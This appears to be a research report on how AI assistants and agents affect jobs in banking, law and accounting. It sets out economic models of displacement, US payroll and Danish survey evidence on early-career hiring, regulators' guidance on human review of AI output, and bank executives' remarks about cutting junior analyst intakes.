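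Bank regulators have moved more slowly. In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, joined the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in revising their guidance on the risks of quantitative models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the guidance leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they were new and changing quickly. An American Banker opinion article, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks should not take the omission to mean that these tools need no oversight.

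By June, regulators had begun asking about banks' use of AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group for state supervisors published questions, document requests and risk levels for examiners to use when inspecting AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

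The OCC published its own framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on 4 November. The title uses the US government's new official term for AI. The main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of a failure grow, however advanced the technology is. The OCC says a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. By the same logic, a draft becomes riskier once its figures go to a client, as in the example above.

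Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the framework's two forms of human control. With a "human in the loop", a person reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it. With a "human on the loop", a person monitors the system and can intervene. UBS's rule that an adviser approves each transaction fits the first, and the quality checks by BNY's managers are closer to the second. Under the framework, the choice depends on factors such as the possible consequences, how easily the bank can reverse them and the volume of work. The framework sets no enforceable requirements, so a bank can decide how many outputs to check and how thoroughly.

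Professions have generally made the user responsible for the accuracy of an AI tool's answers. Irons and colleagues describe how misconduct cases over AI errors led to such policies in law, with similar practices in research and healthcare. Courts have enforced that responsibility against individuals. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, the Delaware dispute over legal fees, the court penalised the lawyer but not his firm.

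## When does automating a task reduce the number of jobs?

Automating a task reduces the number of jobs if employers then do the same amount of work with fewer people. It may not if clients buy more of the work once it becomes cheaper or better. The effect also depends on whether the remaining tasks still need the same people, so it can differ between junior and senior staff.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

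In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) treat production as a set of tasks performed by either people or machines. When a machine takes over a task, people lose that work (the displacement effect). Production also becomes cheaper, so customers buy more and employers need more labour for the tasks people still do (the productivity effect). New tasks that people do better than machines also add work (the reinstatement effect).

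When an assistant takes over copying figures from filings, analysts in a bank's research team lose those hours of work. The bank might then start covering companies that were too small to justify an analyst's time, and it might need someone to write its modelling conventions into an agent's instructions. An assistant is bad for workers if it displaces them from a task without making the work much cheaper.

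In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new tasks always raise the demand for labour, but automation may remove old tasks faster than new ones arrive. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the weak employment growth in the three decades before their paper to faster displacement, fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth.

Over longer periods, new kinds of work can come to account for a large share of jobs. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, notes that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. But Autor and Thompson point out that the workers who benefit from new kinds of expertise are usually not the ones whose expertise has lost its value.

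### How much more would clients buy?

Suppose ten analysts spend 40% of their time reading filings, and an assistant halves that time. Each report then needs 20% less labour. If the bank sells the same number of reports, it needs eight analysts. If the price also falls by 20%, clients may buy more, and the number of analysts becomes

10 × 0.8^(1−e)

where e is the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

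| Elasticity (e) | Change in reports sold | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | +12% | 8.9 |
| 1 | +25% | 10.0 |
| 2 | +56% | 12.5 |

The formula follows from two equations that Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, uses to explain employment in manufacturing:

L = D(p) / A

p = w / A

L is the number of workers, D(p) is the amount customers buy at price p, A is the output per worker and w is the wage. In the example, the assistant raises A by a factor of 1/0.8, so the price falls to 0.8 times its old level. Customers then buy 0.8^(−e) times as many reports, and each report takes 0.8 times as much labour as before.

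This assumes that competition forces the bank to pass on the whole saving. If the bank keeps its old price, it needs eight analysts whatever the elasticity. The formula also treats labour as the only cost. If wages make up half the cost of a report and other costs stay the same, the price falls by only 10%, and with an elasticity of 2 the bank needs

10 × 0.8 × 0.9^(−2) ≈ 9.9

analysts instead of 12.5. The example also leaves out the assistant's own cost, keeps wages and quality constant, and assumes that analysts spend all the saved time on new reports. Checking and leisure would both use up some of it.

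Job numbers at a single bank can also be a poor guide to job numbers across the industry. The bank might sell many more reports by undercutting its rivals, even if investors as a whole buy hardly any more research. Its analysts would then keep their jobs while analysts at other banks lost theirs.

Bessen's history of cotton cloth shows how the elasticity of demand can change. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in the US industry rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed more than three times as many workers. Cloth later became so cheap that most people had as much as they wanted, and further price cuts increased sales only slightly. Employment in one large part of the industry fell from over 300,000 production workers in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, partly because of foreign trade.

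Professional services could follow either pattern. A fund that already receives research on Apple from many banks has little use for another report. But a small business that signs contracts without a lawyer might pay for a review if the price fell far enough.

At Anthropic's finance launch in May 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei argued that if AI automates 90% of a job, the other 10% expands to fill the day and people become about ten times as productive (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). His argument relies on growing demand, since clients would have to buy ten times as much work, or much better work, to keep the same number of people busy. Amodei also warned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "big disruption".

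### When the remaining tasks become the bottleneck

The demand example treats reading and judgment as separate blocks of time. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, instead assume that the qualities of different tasks multiply, so poor work on one task reduces the value of all the others. Workers have a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, they can do the rest more carefully.

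Suppose an analyst spends five hours extracting figures for a report and five hours interpreting them. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and the report's value is the product of the two qualities, so the report is worth 5 × 5 = 25. If an assistant extracts the figures equally well, the analyst can spend all ten hours on interpretation, and the report is worth 5 × 10 = 50. If the assistant's extraction had a quality of 3, the value would still rise from 25 to 30, but with a quality of 2 it would fall to 20.

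Each hour of this analyst's work has become more valuable, yet adding up the exposed tasks would suggest that half of the job is at risk. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that such measures overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another, and that workers' income can rise until machines take over the bottleneck too. But if clients won't pay for a better report, the bank can keep the quality at 25 and use only five hours of the analyst's time.

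In document analysis, the bottleneck may move to checking. Li Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, separates producing a first version from judging whether it is correct. When first versions become cheap, people produce more of them, but the number of people able to judge them stays the same for some time. In simplified form,

share checked = m + (1 − m) × (human checking capacity / human checking needed)

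where m is the share that software can check mechanically, such as totals that must add up. If m is 20% and staff have time for half of the remaining checks, the share checked is 60%. If the volume of drafts then doubles, it falls to 40%.

When checking is the bottleneck, a bank can employ more people who can check, or leave more work unchecked. The harm an error could do therefore affects employment too. The bottleneck should raise demand for experienced reviewers of client figures much more than for reviewers of internal summaries.

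It also matters whether the bank can separate the bottleneck from the rest of the job. Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that employers pay for whole jobs, so AI's effect depends on how costly it is to split a job up. According to Princeton's summary of a talk on this research, radiologists remain among the best-paid medical specialists, and hospitals are hiring record numbers of them, despite a 2016 warning that AI would displace them. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide hard cases.

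In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Joshua Gans shows that keeping a senior job whole can preserve that job while eliminating the less expert role that used to perform the automated task. For example, a senior analyst might run the assistant instead of asking a junior for a draft.

### Whether AI takes the simple tasks or the expert ones

Automation can also change who is qualified for a job. Between 1980 and 2018, the US accounting and inventory clerks that Autor and Thompson compared fared very differently:

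| Occupation | Change in employment | Change in real hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | −32% | +39% |
| Inventory clerks | +175% | −13% |

Software automated accounting clerks' simpler tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and left them with problems that required training. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so pay rose and employment fell. Inventory clerks instead lost their more expert tasks, such as working out prices, and kept the counting and stocking. More people could do the job, which raised employment and held down pay.

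Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They measured expertise by how specialised the words in each task description were. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by 18%.

They acknowledge another possible explanation for the fall in the number of accounting clerks. Their model assumes an elasticity of demand above 1, but if businesses already had all the bookkeeping they wanted, greater productivity alone would have meant fewer clerks.

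The same task can be simple in one job and expert in another. Extracting figures is a minor part of a senior analyst's work but may be the most skilled part of a data clerk's. An assistant that only extracts figures should therefore make the analyst's job more specialised and the clerk's less so.

If assistants also become reliable at interpreting footnotes, the analyst's remaining work may need less training, and more people could compete for it. But for now, the assistant's answers are hard to check, and a non-expert who can't tell when one is wrong can't replace the analyst, even if the assistant writes every draft.

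### The case that agents are different

Cash machines reduced the number of tellers each bank branch needed. But branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers rose for about 25 years, according to pushandutt's *How to AI?*. Mobile banking then helped make the branches unnecessary. The earlier assistants resemble cash machines because they took over single tasks within an analyst's job. An agent that takes over the whole workflow could have an effect more like mobile banking's.

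*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows why employers might give AI a whole workflow even when people do parts of it better. In the paper's model, a person checks only the final output of a chain of AI steps, so a longer chain needs no additional checks.

Suppose an assistant can find the figures, read the footnotes and update the financial model. It succeeds 90% of the time on the first and last steps but only 60% of the time on the footnotes, which an analyst can read in 15 minutes. Checking takes 20 minutes for any output, and the assistant starts again if the check finds an error. On the footnotes alone, the assistant would use up 20/0.6 ≈ 33 minutes of checking, so the analyst should read them. But then the other two steps each need their own check, and the total human time is

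20/0.9 + 15 + 20/0.9 ≈ 59 minutes

If the assistant does all three steps, it is

20 / (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 41 minutes

The bank saves time by giving the assistant a step that the analyst does better. The example assumes that the final check catches every error, which is optimistic when the error is an omitted footnote.

In this model, better AI may change little until it can reliably handle a longer chain of steps. The employer then reorganises the work all at once, and might hire one person, possibly with less training, to check the result. Demirer and colleagues found that the steps people already give to AI tend to be next to each other in a workflow, as the model predicts. This evidence concerns how people use AI and doesn't show that jobs have disappeared.

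*Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, gives another reason to expect a delay. An analyst may keep reading filings after an assistant can do it, because the reading improves the analyst's judgment on other tasks. Once machines can do those tasks too, the analyst has no reason to keep reading. Small effects from today's assistants would then be weak evidence of the effects of later ones.

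The most worrying possibility for workers is that AI also takes over the checking. It would only need to be better or cheaper than people, who often miss errors. In the fact-checking study described earlier, the model alone was right more often than people working unaided.

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) considers companies staffed entirely by AI agents. In its model, employment changes gradually when AI replaces workers inside firms that use both people and AI. Employment can fall suddenly if AI agents learn to coordinate so well that AI-only firms outcompete firms that employ people. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, present this as a scenario, not a forecast.

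Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers the extreme case in which AI can do all economically valuable work. The economy then eventually automates every bottleneck, and pay converges to the value of the computing power that could replace each worker. If $50 of computing could produce an analyst's quarterly update, a bank would have little reason to pay a person much more for it.

### Why people might still be needed

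The main reply, made by Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, is that the time people have to check AI's work, not the supply of machine intelligence, will limit what AI adds to the economy. A second model may miss the same errors as the first, so its approval can create false confidence. Clients and regulators also want someone to take responsibility for mistakes. Li Gan similarly assumes in an economic model that people will keep doing some of the checking, however capable AI becomes.

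Imas and colleagues add that AI agents still coordinate poorly. They cite a 2025 study in which teams of agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks. Models have improved a great deal since then, so poor coordination is a weaker reason than legal responsibility to expect lasting demand for people.

But taking responsibility for the work may not require many people. The equity team in the earlier example spends 2,400 hours a year on 240 updates. If agents did everything except a two-hour human review of each update, the team would need 480 hours. The bank would have to produce five times as many updates to keep everyone busy.

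Employers may also choose not to check AI output. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms towards this, because firms keep the savings while others bear part of the damage. Human checking could therefore remain valuable without protecting the jobs of the people who do it. The need for human checking makes a complete end to human work less likely, but it is a much weaker reason to expect staff numbers to stay at current levels.

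### What to look for in the data

Several of these arguments imply that juniors are at greater risk, because juniors spend more of their time retrieving information, drafting and summarising, the tasks that overlap most with what AI can do. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) points out that AI can make each junior more productive while employers need fewer of them. The risk should be much smaller where juniors do complex work.

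Any shortage of seniors would appear much later. Suppose a bank cuts its yearly intake of juniors by 40%, and juniors take seven years to become senior. For seven years, the number of seniors stays the same. Li Gan's illustrative model has 3.3% of seniors leaving each year, so ten years after that their number would be down by about

0.4 × (1 − 0.967^10) ≈ 11%

Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop": by automating entry-level work, firms remove the practice that produces their future checkers.

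The table applies the arguments to professional firms. Most of the models describe whole occupations or firms, so some of the predictions for juniors and seniors are inferences.

| Argument | Juniors | Seniors | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task model (Acemoglu and Restrepo) | Fewer, unless growth and new tasks replace the lost work | More work if output grows around the tasks they keep | Under pressure where AI takes over tasks, unless growth or new tasks offset it |
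| Demand (Bessen) | More if elasticity is above 1, fewer if below | Same as for juniors | Rises or falls with the demand for labour |
| Bottleneck (Gans and Goldfarb) | Fewer if seniors can use the assistant without them | In greater demand for judgment and checking | Rises for people who do the remaining tasks |
| AI takes simple tasks (Autor and Thompson) | Fewer people qualify | Work becomes more specialised | Rises |
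| AI takes expert tasks (Autor and Thompson) | Entry becomes easier | Lose part of their advantage | Falls |
| Lost practice (Li Gan) | Fewer at once | Little change for years, then fewer | Rises for seniors if checkers become scarce |
| Whole workflows (Demirer and colleagues) | Little change, then a sudden drop | One checker may replace several people | Falls if checking needs less training |

A fall in junior hiring would fit most of these arguments, so telling some of them apart also requires data on pay. If employers simply want less junior work, pay for new juniors should stagnate or fall. If the remaining work requires more expertise, employers should hire fewer juniors but pay them more.

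## What do payroll and hiring data show about displacement?

US payroll records show no general loss of jobs since ChatGPT appeared, but they do show fewer people in their early twenties working in the occupations most exposed to AI, mainly because employers are hiring fewer of them. Researchers disagree about how much of this decline AI has caused. Young people's employment has also weakened in Denmark, where the data show which employers use chatbots, but it has weakened no more at those employers than at others.

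### Young workers in US payroll records

The payroll company ADP serves US firms that together employ more than 26 million people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the August revision of a 2025 paper, follows a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, the firms in the set had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. The Stanford researchers matched job titles to occupations and sorted the occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

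Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6%. In the most exposed group it grew by about 4%, so the researchers see no sign of economy-wide displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The study's headline figure combines these two changes:

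1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.19

Young people's employment in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations rose by about 10%.

The same measure was 15% in July 2025, so the gap has widened. Earlier versions of the paper reported 13% and 16%, but those figures are not comparable with the 19% because they came from a method that adjusted for changes at each firm.

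The rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell after 2022, at least as much as it did in the least exposed jobs. The difference between the two groups of jobs was in hiring. A separate study of unemployment claims in California, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found some signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates, so layoffs may still play a part in some places.

Weak hiring could be due to a general slowdown unrelated to AI. A slowdown most affects people who don't yet have a job, and exposed occupations take on more of their entrants at 22 or later because they more often require a degree. The researchers tested this explanation by looking at occupations that don't require a degree and at workers aged 18 to 21, and found a similar gap in both.

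They also used the Anthropic Economic Index's figures for automation and augmentation. In occupations one standard deviation above the average for automation, employment of young workers grew by about 10 percentage points less. For workers over 50, the difference was less than one point. Heavier augmentation had no clear association with young workers' employment growth, but was associated with about two points more growth among those aged 41 to 49. Rising interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern, so it is some of the better evidence that AI is involved.

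Pay has changed much less than employment. Starting salaries for young people showed no obvious relation to AI exposure, so it is unclear from them whether the remaining junior work has become more or less skilled. Two opposite effects may have cancelled out, or employers may be slow to change salaries. The records also leave out bonuses, which matter a great deal in banking.

### Other explanations for the gap

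Exposed occupations differ from the others in many ways besides AI. The researchers therefore compared the most exposed group with the least exposed while adjusting for some of these differences, using firms with records back to 2018:

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth at ages 22 to 25, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
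| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, at least on this measure, but adjusting for education halves it. After all three adjustments, the remaining gap could be due to chance.

Whether to adjust for education depends on why graduates fared badly. The adjustment is right if the pandemic disrupted their schooling and made them less attractive to employers. But if AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as the ends of a range. A more precise comparison is difficult because graduates make up at most 35% of workers in each of the least exposed occupations.

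The evidence on displacement has a serious gap for finance and law. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, employment fell overall, but occupations more exposed to AI did not do much worse than less exposed ones. A young analyst who can't find a job may be facing a poor market for graduates in general.

The timing of the decline is also hard to explain. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed early in the pandemic, then fell by about 30. Roughly 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, and the other 17 took young people's relative employment below its 2018 and 2019 level. The decline continued for more than three years after the boom had unwound, which is longer than a temporary pandemic effect should have lasted. But SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers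 date the weaker hiring of exposed young workers in the US and UK from 2022, and ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year.

National survey data show a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed young workers fell behind the least exposed by 13.2 points in the ADP sample but by only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, and the survey gap could be due to chance. ADP's clients include few very small firms, and the study's main sample keeps only firms that survived throughout. If young people moved to start-ups, the payroll records would include the loss of their old jobs but not their new ones.

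However, the payroll data and the national survey differ mostly in education, health and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, which include banks, law firms and accountants, their estimates of the gap are close, at 23.1 points in the payroll data and 21.3 in the survey. The survey's margin of error is wide, though, from about 7 to 35 points.

The estimates that compare workers within the same firm have become less dependable. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' own summary of the revision, reports that these estimates still point in the same direction but now depend more on technical choices. It presents the whole pattern as descriptive and does not claim to measure what AI caused.

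### What counts as exposed

The main payroll results use the same 2023 task ratings as the observed exposure measure. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could double the speed at which it is done, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. The scores don't depend on whether anyone uses AI for the task.

Anthropic's researchers Massenkoff and McCrory also count actual use of Claude, which greatly changes how exposed some occupations appear. Financial analysts are in the second most exposed of the five groups in the payroll study, but they are among the ten most exposed occupations on Anthropic's measure. Observed use also fits US government job forecasts slightly better than the ratings alone. Forecast job growth between 2024 and 2034 is 0.6 points lower for every 10 points of observed exposure, but shows no such relation to the ratings alone.

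The choice of exposure measure makes little difference to the main finding in the payroll data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other measures, and on each one employment of young workers in the most exposed group fell by 10% to 13%. The results for augmentation are less stable. With Anthropic's data from March 2025, employment of young workers grew quickly in the occupations with the most augmentation, but the results with later data were mixed.

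The results also depend on whether researchers compare occupations, industries or regions. A review by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) compares two US studies. Johnston and Makridis found that employment rose more in sectors with greater exposure to AI. Tucker compared industries within states and found less hiring of early-career workers, although some of that trend may have begun before ChatGPT. Both findings could be right if growing sectors hired experienced people instead of beginners.

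Every comparison of workers more and less exposed to AI has the problem that the groups were different to begin with. In Anthropic's data, the most exposed quarter of workers earned 47% more than those with no exposure just before ChatGPT's release, and 17.4% had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed group. Comparing the two groups partly means comparing analysts with cooks, so a change in the economy that favours restaurants over offices could look like an effect of AI.

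### Danish employers with and without chatbots

A better test would compare firms that use AI with similar firms that don't. ADP conceals its clients' identities, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could only compare states. Employment in the most exposed group of young workers fell most, by about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most heavily, but those states may differ in other ways.

In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces and linked their answers to official records of earnings, hours and occupation (*Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, 2026). The workers came from 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountancy, law and financial advice. About 43% had employers that encouraged them to use chatbots. Otherwise similar firms differed widely in whether they encouraged chatbot use, so the researchers could compare them.

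A difference-in-differences study compared changes in earnings and hours after November 2022. Chatbot users earned more than non-users, but this was already true before chatbots existed. The estimates rule out an average effect on earnings or hours of more than 2%, and the result was the same for daily users. Total hours changed no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at other workplaces.

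Early-career employment fell in several exposed occupations in Denmark too, including law, marketing and software development. But the share of early-career workers at encouraging workplaces did not fall faster than elsewhere, and the estimates rule out an effect larger than a third of a percentage point. Since 43% of workplaces encouraged use, the most that this could have taken off the overall share is

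0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

The actual share fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from about 8%, between October 2022 and December 2024. So even in the worst case, chatbot use at the adopting firms explains less than a quarter of the decline.

This is the strongest evidence against the simple story that firms buy AI and then stop hiring juniors. However, the records end in December 2024, before agents were common in offices, and many workplaces counted as non-adopters had some AI use, so the comparison is between more and less use of fairly limited tools. At workplaces with no chatbot policy, tool or training, 41% of workers had used a chatbot for work, while at those with all three, only 28% used one daily.

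The method would also miss an effect that was the same for both groups of firms. If a law firm leaves a junior post empty because it expects AI to do the work in two years, its hiring falls before it adopts AI. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such anticipation as a possible cause of the decline. They think effects on non-adopters have been small, partly because 99.5% of workers who didn't use chatbots reported no effect on their earnings. But that figure covers only people with jobs, so it provides little evidence about people whom employers never hired.

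The earlier end date only partly explains why the Danish and US results look different. Most of the US gap had opened by 2024, when it was 13 points, and it later reached about 20. The declines are similar, but the disagreement over what caused them is harder to resolve.

Chatbots may have helped some people into new work. By December 2024, Danish users had moved into new occupations more often than non-users, especially IT support and to some extent office work. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 points faster than those of other employed people. There was no such effect in accountancy, where the need for several years of formal education limits entry.

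### Graduates looking for work

If employers were hiring fewer young people, unemployment among new graduates should rise. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such a rise in the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education, focusing on June, July and August 2026. Graduate unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so they compared those months with earlier summers.

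Unemployment among young graduates did not jump, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Official figures count people as unemployed only if they have recently looked for work, so Fairlie and Wu added graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching. This raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but the broader rate still did not rise significantly in 2026. They did find some evidence linking higher unemployment to occupations that allow remote work.

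These results are compatible with the payroll study. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now manages a shop counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's data, but is missing from the exposed occupation in ADP's. Fairlie and Wu also compare 2026 with the four previous years, so any damage that had built up since 2023 would already be partly in their baseline. Their results do make it unlikely that graduate employment suddenly collapsed in 2026, as some executives had predicted.

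Massenkoff and McCrory used the same government survey to examine unemployment and hiring. Unemployment among the most exposed workers rose very slightly relative to workers with no exposure, but the change could be due to chance. Their method would have detected a difference of about one percentage point, so it would have detected a white-collar version of the 2007–2009 recession, which they illustrate as a doubling of unemployment in the exposed group from 3% to 6%.

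The monthly share of people aged 22 to 25 who started a job in a highly exposed occupation fell by about half a percentage point, while the share starting in unexposed occupations stayed at about 2%. Over the period since ChatGPT's release, the fall averaged 14%, which was only just statistically significant. There was no such fall among workers over 25. The young people who did not move into exposed occupations may have stayed in their old jobs, taken different ones or returned to education. Survey respondents also often report job changes inaccurately.

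The finding still has some value as evidence because it comes from a different dataset and is in the same direction as the payroll study's result. Anthropic sells the technology, and its chief executive has warned publicly about job losses, so the company has an interest in either conclusion.

### What finance chiefs report

Another approach is to ask employers directly. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 executives, mostly chief financial officers, between November 2025 and January 2026. Most came from the CFO Survey, which Duke University runs with two regional Federal Reserve banks. The executives estimated AI's effect on employment at their own firms, both so far and for 2026.

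The surveyed executives reported a negligible effect for 2025. For 2026, large companies expected AI to reduce their workforce by 0.8%, while smaller ones expected modest growth. After weighting the answers to resemble the US economy, the researchers put the expected loss at less than 0.4% of jobs. Fortune (2026) puts this at about 502,000 roles, roughly half of them white-collar, and reports that 44% of the executives planned some cuts related to AI. The 44% includes firms that plan to cut even a single post, so it can be high while the expected share of jobs lost is small.

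The small effect on jobs fits the small effect on output. The executives believed that AI had raised productivity by 1.8% in 2025, but the changes in revenue and staff that they attributed to AI implied a much smaller gain. In skilled services, including finance, the implied gain was about 0.8%. An employer that gets less than 1% more out of each worker has little scope to cut staff without producing less.

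The survey shows more clearly which work firms expect to change. *How Might AI Change the Workplace* (2026), the researchers' summary, lists accounting, finance and analysis among the tasks that executives most often expected AI to enhance. The tasks they expected it to replace included data entry, administration and customer service. On average, firms expected the share of routine clerical workers to fall by about two percentage points by 2028.

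Chief financial officers run accounting and finance departments, so they may find it easier to imagine AI replacing someone else's staff. Their forecasts of sales and wages have been accurate, but they have much less experience predicting AI's effects. Conditions have also changed since they answered. The Richmond Fed's *CFOs Concerned About Inflation, Cost Pressures* (2026) reports that in the second quarter slightly fewer firms were hiring and noticeably more were laying off workers, for all reasons combined.

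### Evidence on individual tasks

Employment figures show a displaced task only if someone loses a job or fails to get one. Freelance platforms are closer to a market for single tasks, because clients there can buy one translation or one article. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) found that freelancers in the most affected occupations got less work and earned less after ChatGPT appeared. *Winners and Losers of Generative AI* (Teutloff and colleagues, 2025) found that demand for writing and translation fell below its earlier trend, most sharply for short jobs.

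Displacement is clearer in freelance work than in the payroll data. But a client can replace a freelancer with a chatbot immediately, without paying redundancy or reorganising a department. A bank that no longer needs an analyst to summarise filings still needs someone to talk to clients and defend the forecast, so losing that task may not eliminate the job.

Job advertisements are harder to interpret, because a rise in advertisements may not mean a rise in hiring. Employers can now use AI to write them with almost no effort, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Wiles and Horton suggesting that employers therefore advertise more posts that they are less intent on filling.

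The conclusion can also depend on the data source. Lambert and Schindler used job advertisements and online professional profiles, and found that the link between AI exposure and weaker junior employment shrank considerably once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with payroll records, and AI exposure still predicted a falling share of juniors among new hires. The results may differ because the payroll analysis identified juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler used the seniority of the role. A 35-year-old who changes career to become a junior accountant would count as junior by role but not by age.

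In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users said they spent some of the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. Suh and Oh's indirect evidence from South Korea suggested that workers used the time for leisure instead, but Danish workers may have been reluctant to admit to longer breaks in an official survey.

Chatbots also created work. About 8% of users whose employers had no chatbot initiatives had taken on entirely new tasks, compared with about 17% of those whose employers had them. Reviewing the quality of AI output and dealing with ethics and compliance made up 35% of the new AI-related tasks. About another quarter involved fitting the tools into the workplace, for example when legal staff wrote rules for their use. Some people who had never used a chatbot also had new work, notably teachers who had to detect homework written by AI.

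In this survey, tasks changed well before employment did. Chatbots displaced some tasks, and workers filled the time with other work at the same employer. But the survey recorded what workers said in late 2024, so it doesn't show how long employers will keep finding other work for them.

### Analysts, accountants and lawyers

All three professions are in the two groups of occupations where young people's employment dropped by 11% in the US payroll data. Accountants are in the most exposed group, along with bookkeeping clerks, paralegals and legal secretaries. Financial analysts and lawyers are in the next group. These occupations did not necessarily all lose young workers, since employment at ages 22 to 25 rose in about 30% of the occupations in the most exposed group. The paper's case studies cover software developers and customer service staff, among others, but none of the three professions.

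National surveys are too small to fill the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the Current Population Survey very noisy when they divided it by both age and occupation. Suppose a survey happened to include 50 young financial analysts in each of two years. The standard error of the change between the two counts would be about

√(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2

or 20%. Employment would have to change by roughly 40% before the researchers could be confident that it had changed at all. A real decline of 19% could easily go unnoticed, and an apparent one could easily be chance.

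The most direct evidence on accountants and legal staff comes from the Danish study, which found no significant effect of chatbot adoption on earnings, total employment or early-career jobs in either profession, though the margins of error are again wide. Early-career employment fell across the Danish legal professions, but firms that encouraged chatbots did not drive the decline.

There is less evidence on financial analysts. The Danish study covers financial advisers, who mostly do different work. People use Claude for a large share of analysts' tasks, but unemployment has not visibly risen among exposed workers generally. The payroll records and the national survey agree closely for professional, information and financial services, so something has probably happened to young workers in that part of the economy. But that category also includes software firms and call centres, so the figures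 can't show how much of the decline took place in banks' research departments.

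## Are banks and professional firms hiring fewer juniors because of AI?

Banks' published intake figures show small declines or none, although several executives expect AI to reduce hiring. Some banks have also cut jobs and cited AI as a reason. The case closest to document analysis is Berenberg, a German private bank that cut about 30 of its 100 equity research staff in November 2026, but even there AI may not be the main cause.

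### What banks have said

The most dramatic figure comes from a June 2026 Bloomberg report, republished by Fortune as *Banks lay groundwork for mass workforce cuts as AI takes hold* (2026). Debasish Patnaik, who leads the arm of McKinsey that sells advice on AI, said banks were cutting their classes of junior analysts by as much as two-thirds. He added that about 62% of banks' AI talent came from those classes. The two-thirds figure describes the largest cut, not a typical one, and the report doesn't name a bank that had made it.

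Two years earlier, the finance jobs site eFinancialCareers had relayed a New York Times report that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were considering cutting new analyst classes by the same fraction, two-thirds, as AI took over tasks such as building pitchbooks. Intern numbers since then don't suggest that Goldman, at least, made the cut.

Chief executives have mostly spoken about jobs in general. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan said in December 2025 that AI "will eliminate jobs", and Jane Fraser of Citigroup said that some jobs "will no longer be required". Bill Winters of Standard Chartered described replacing "lower-value human capital" with investment, and later apologised. In these remarks, none of them gave a number or specified which tasks would go.

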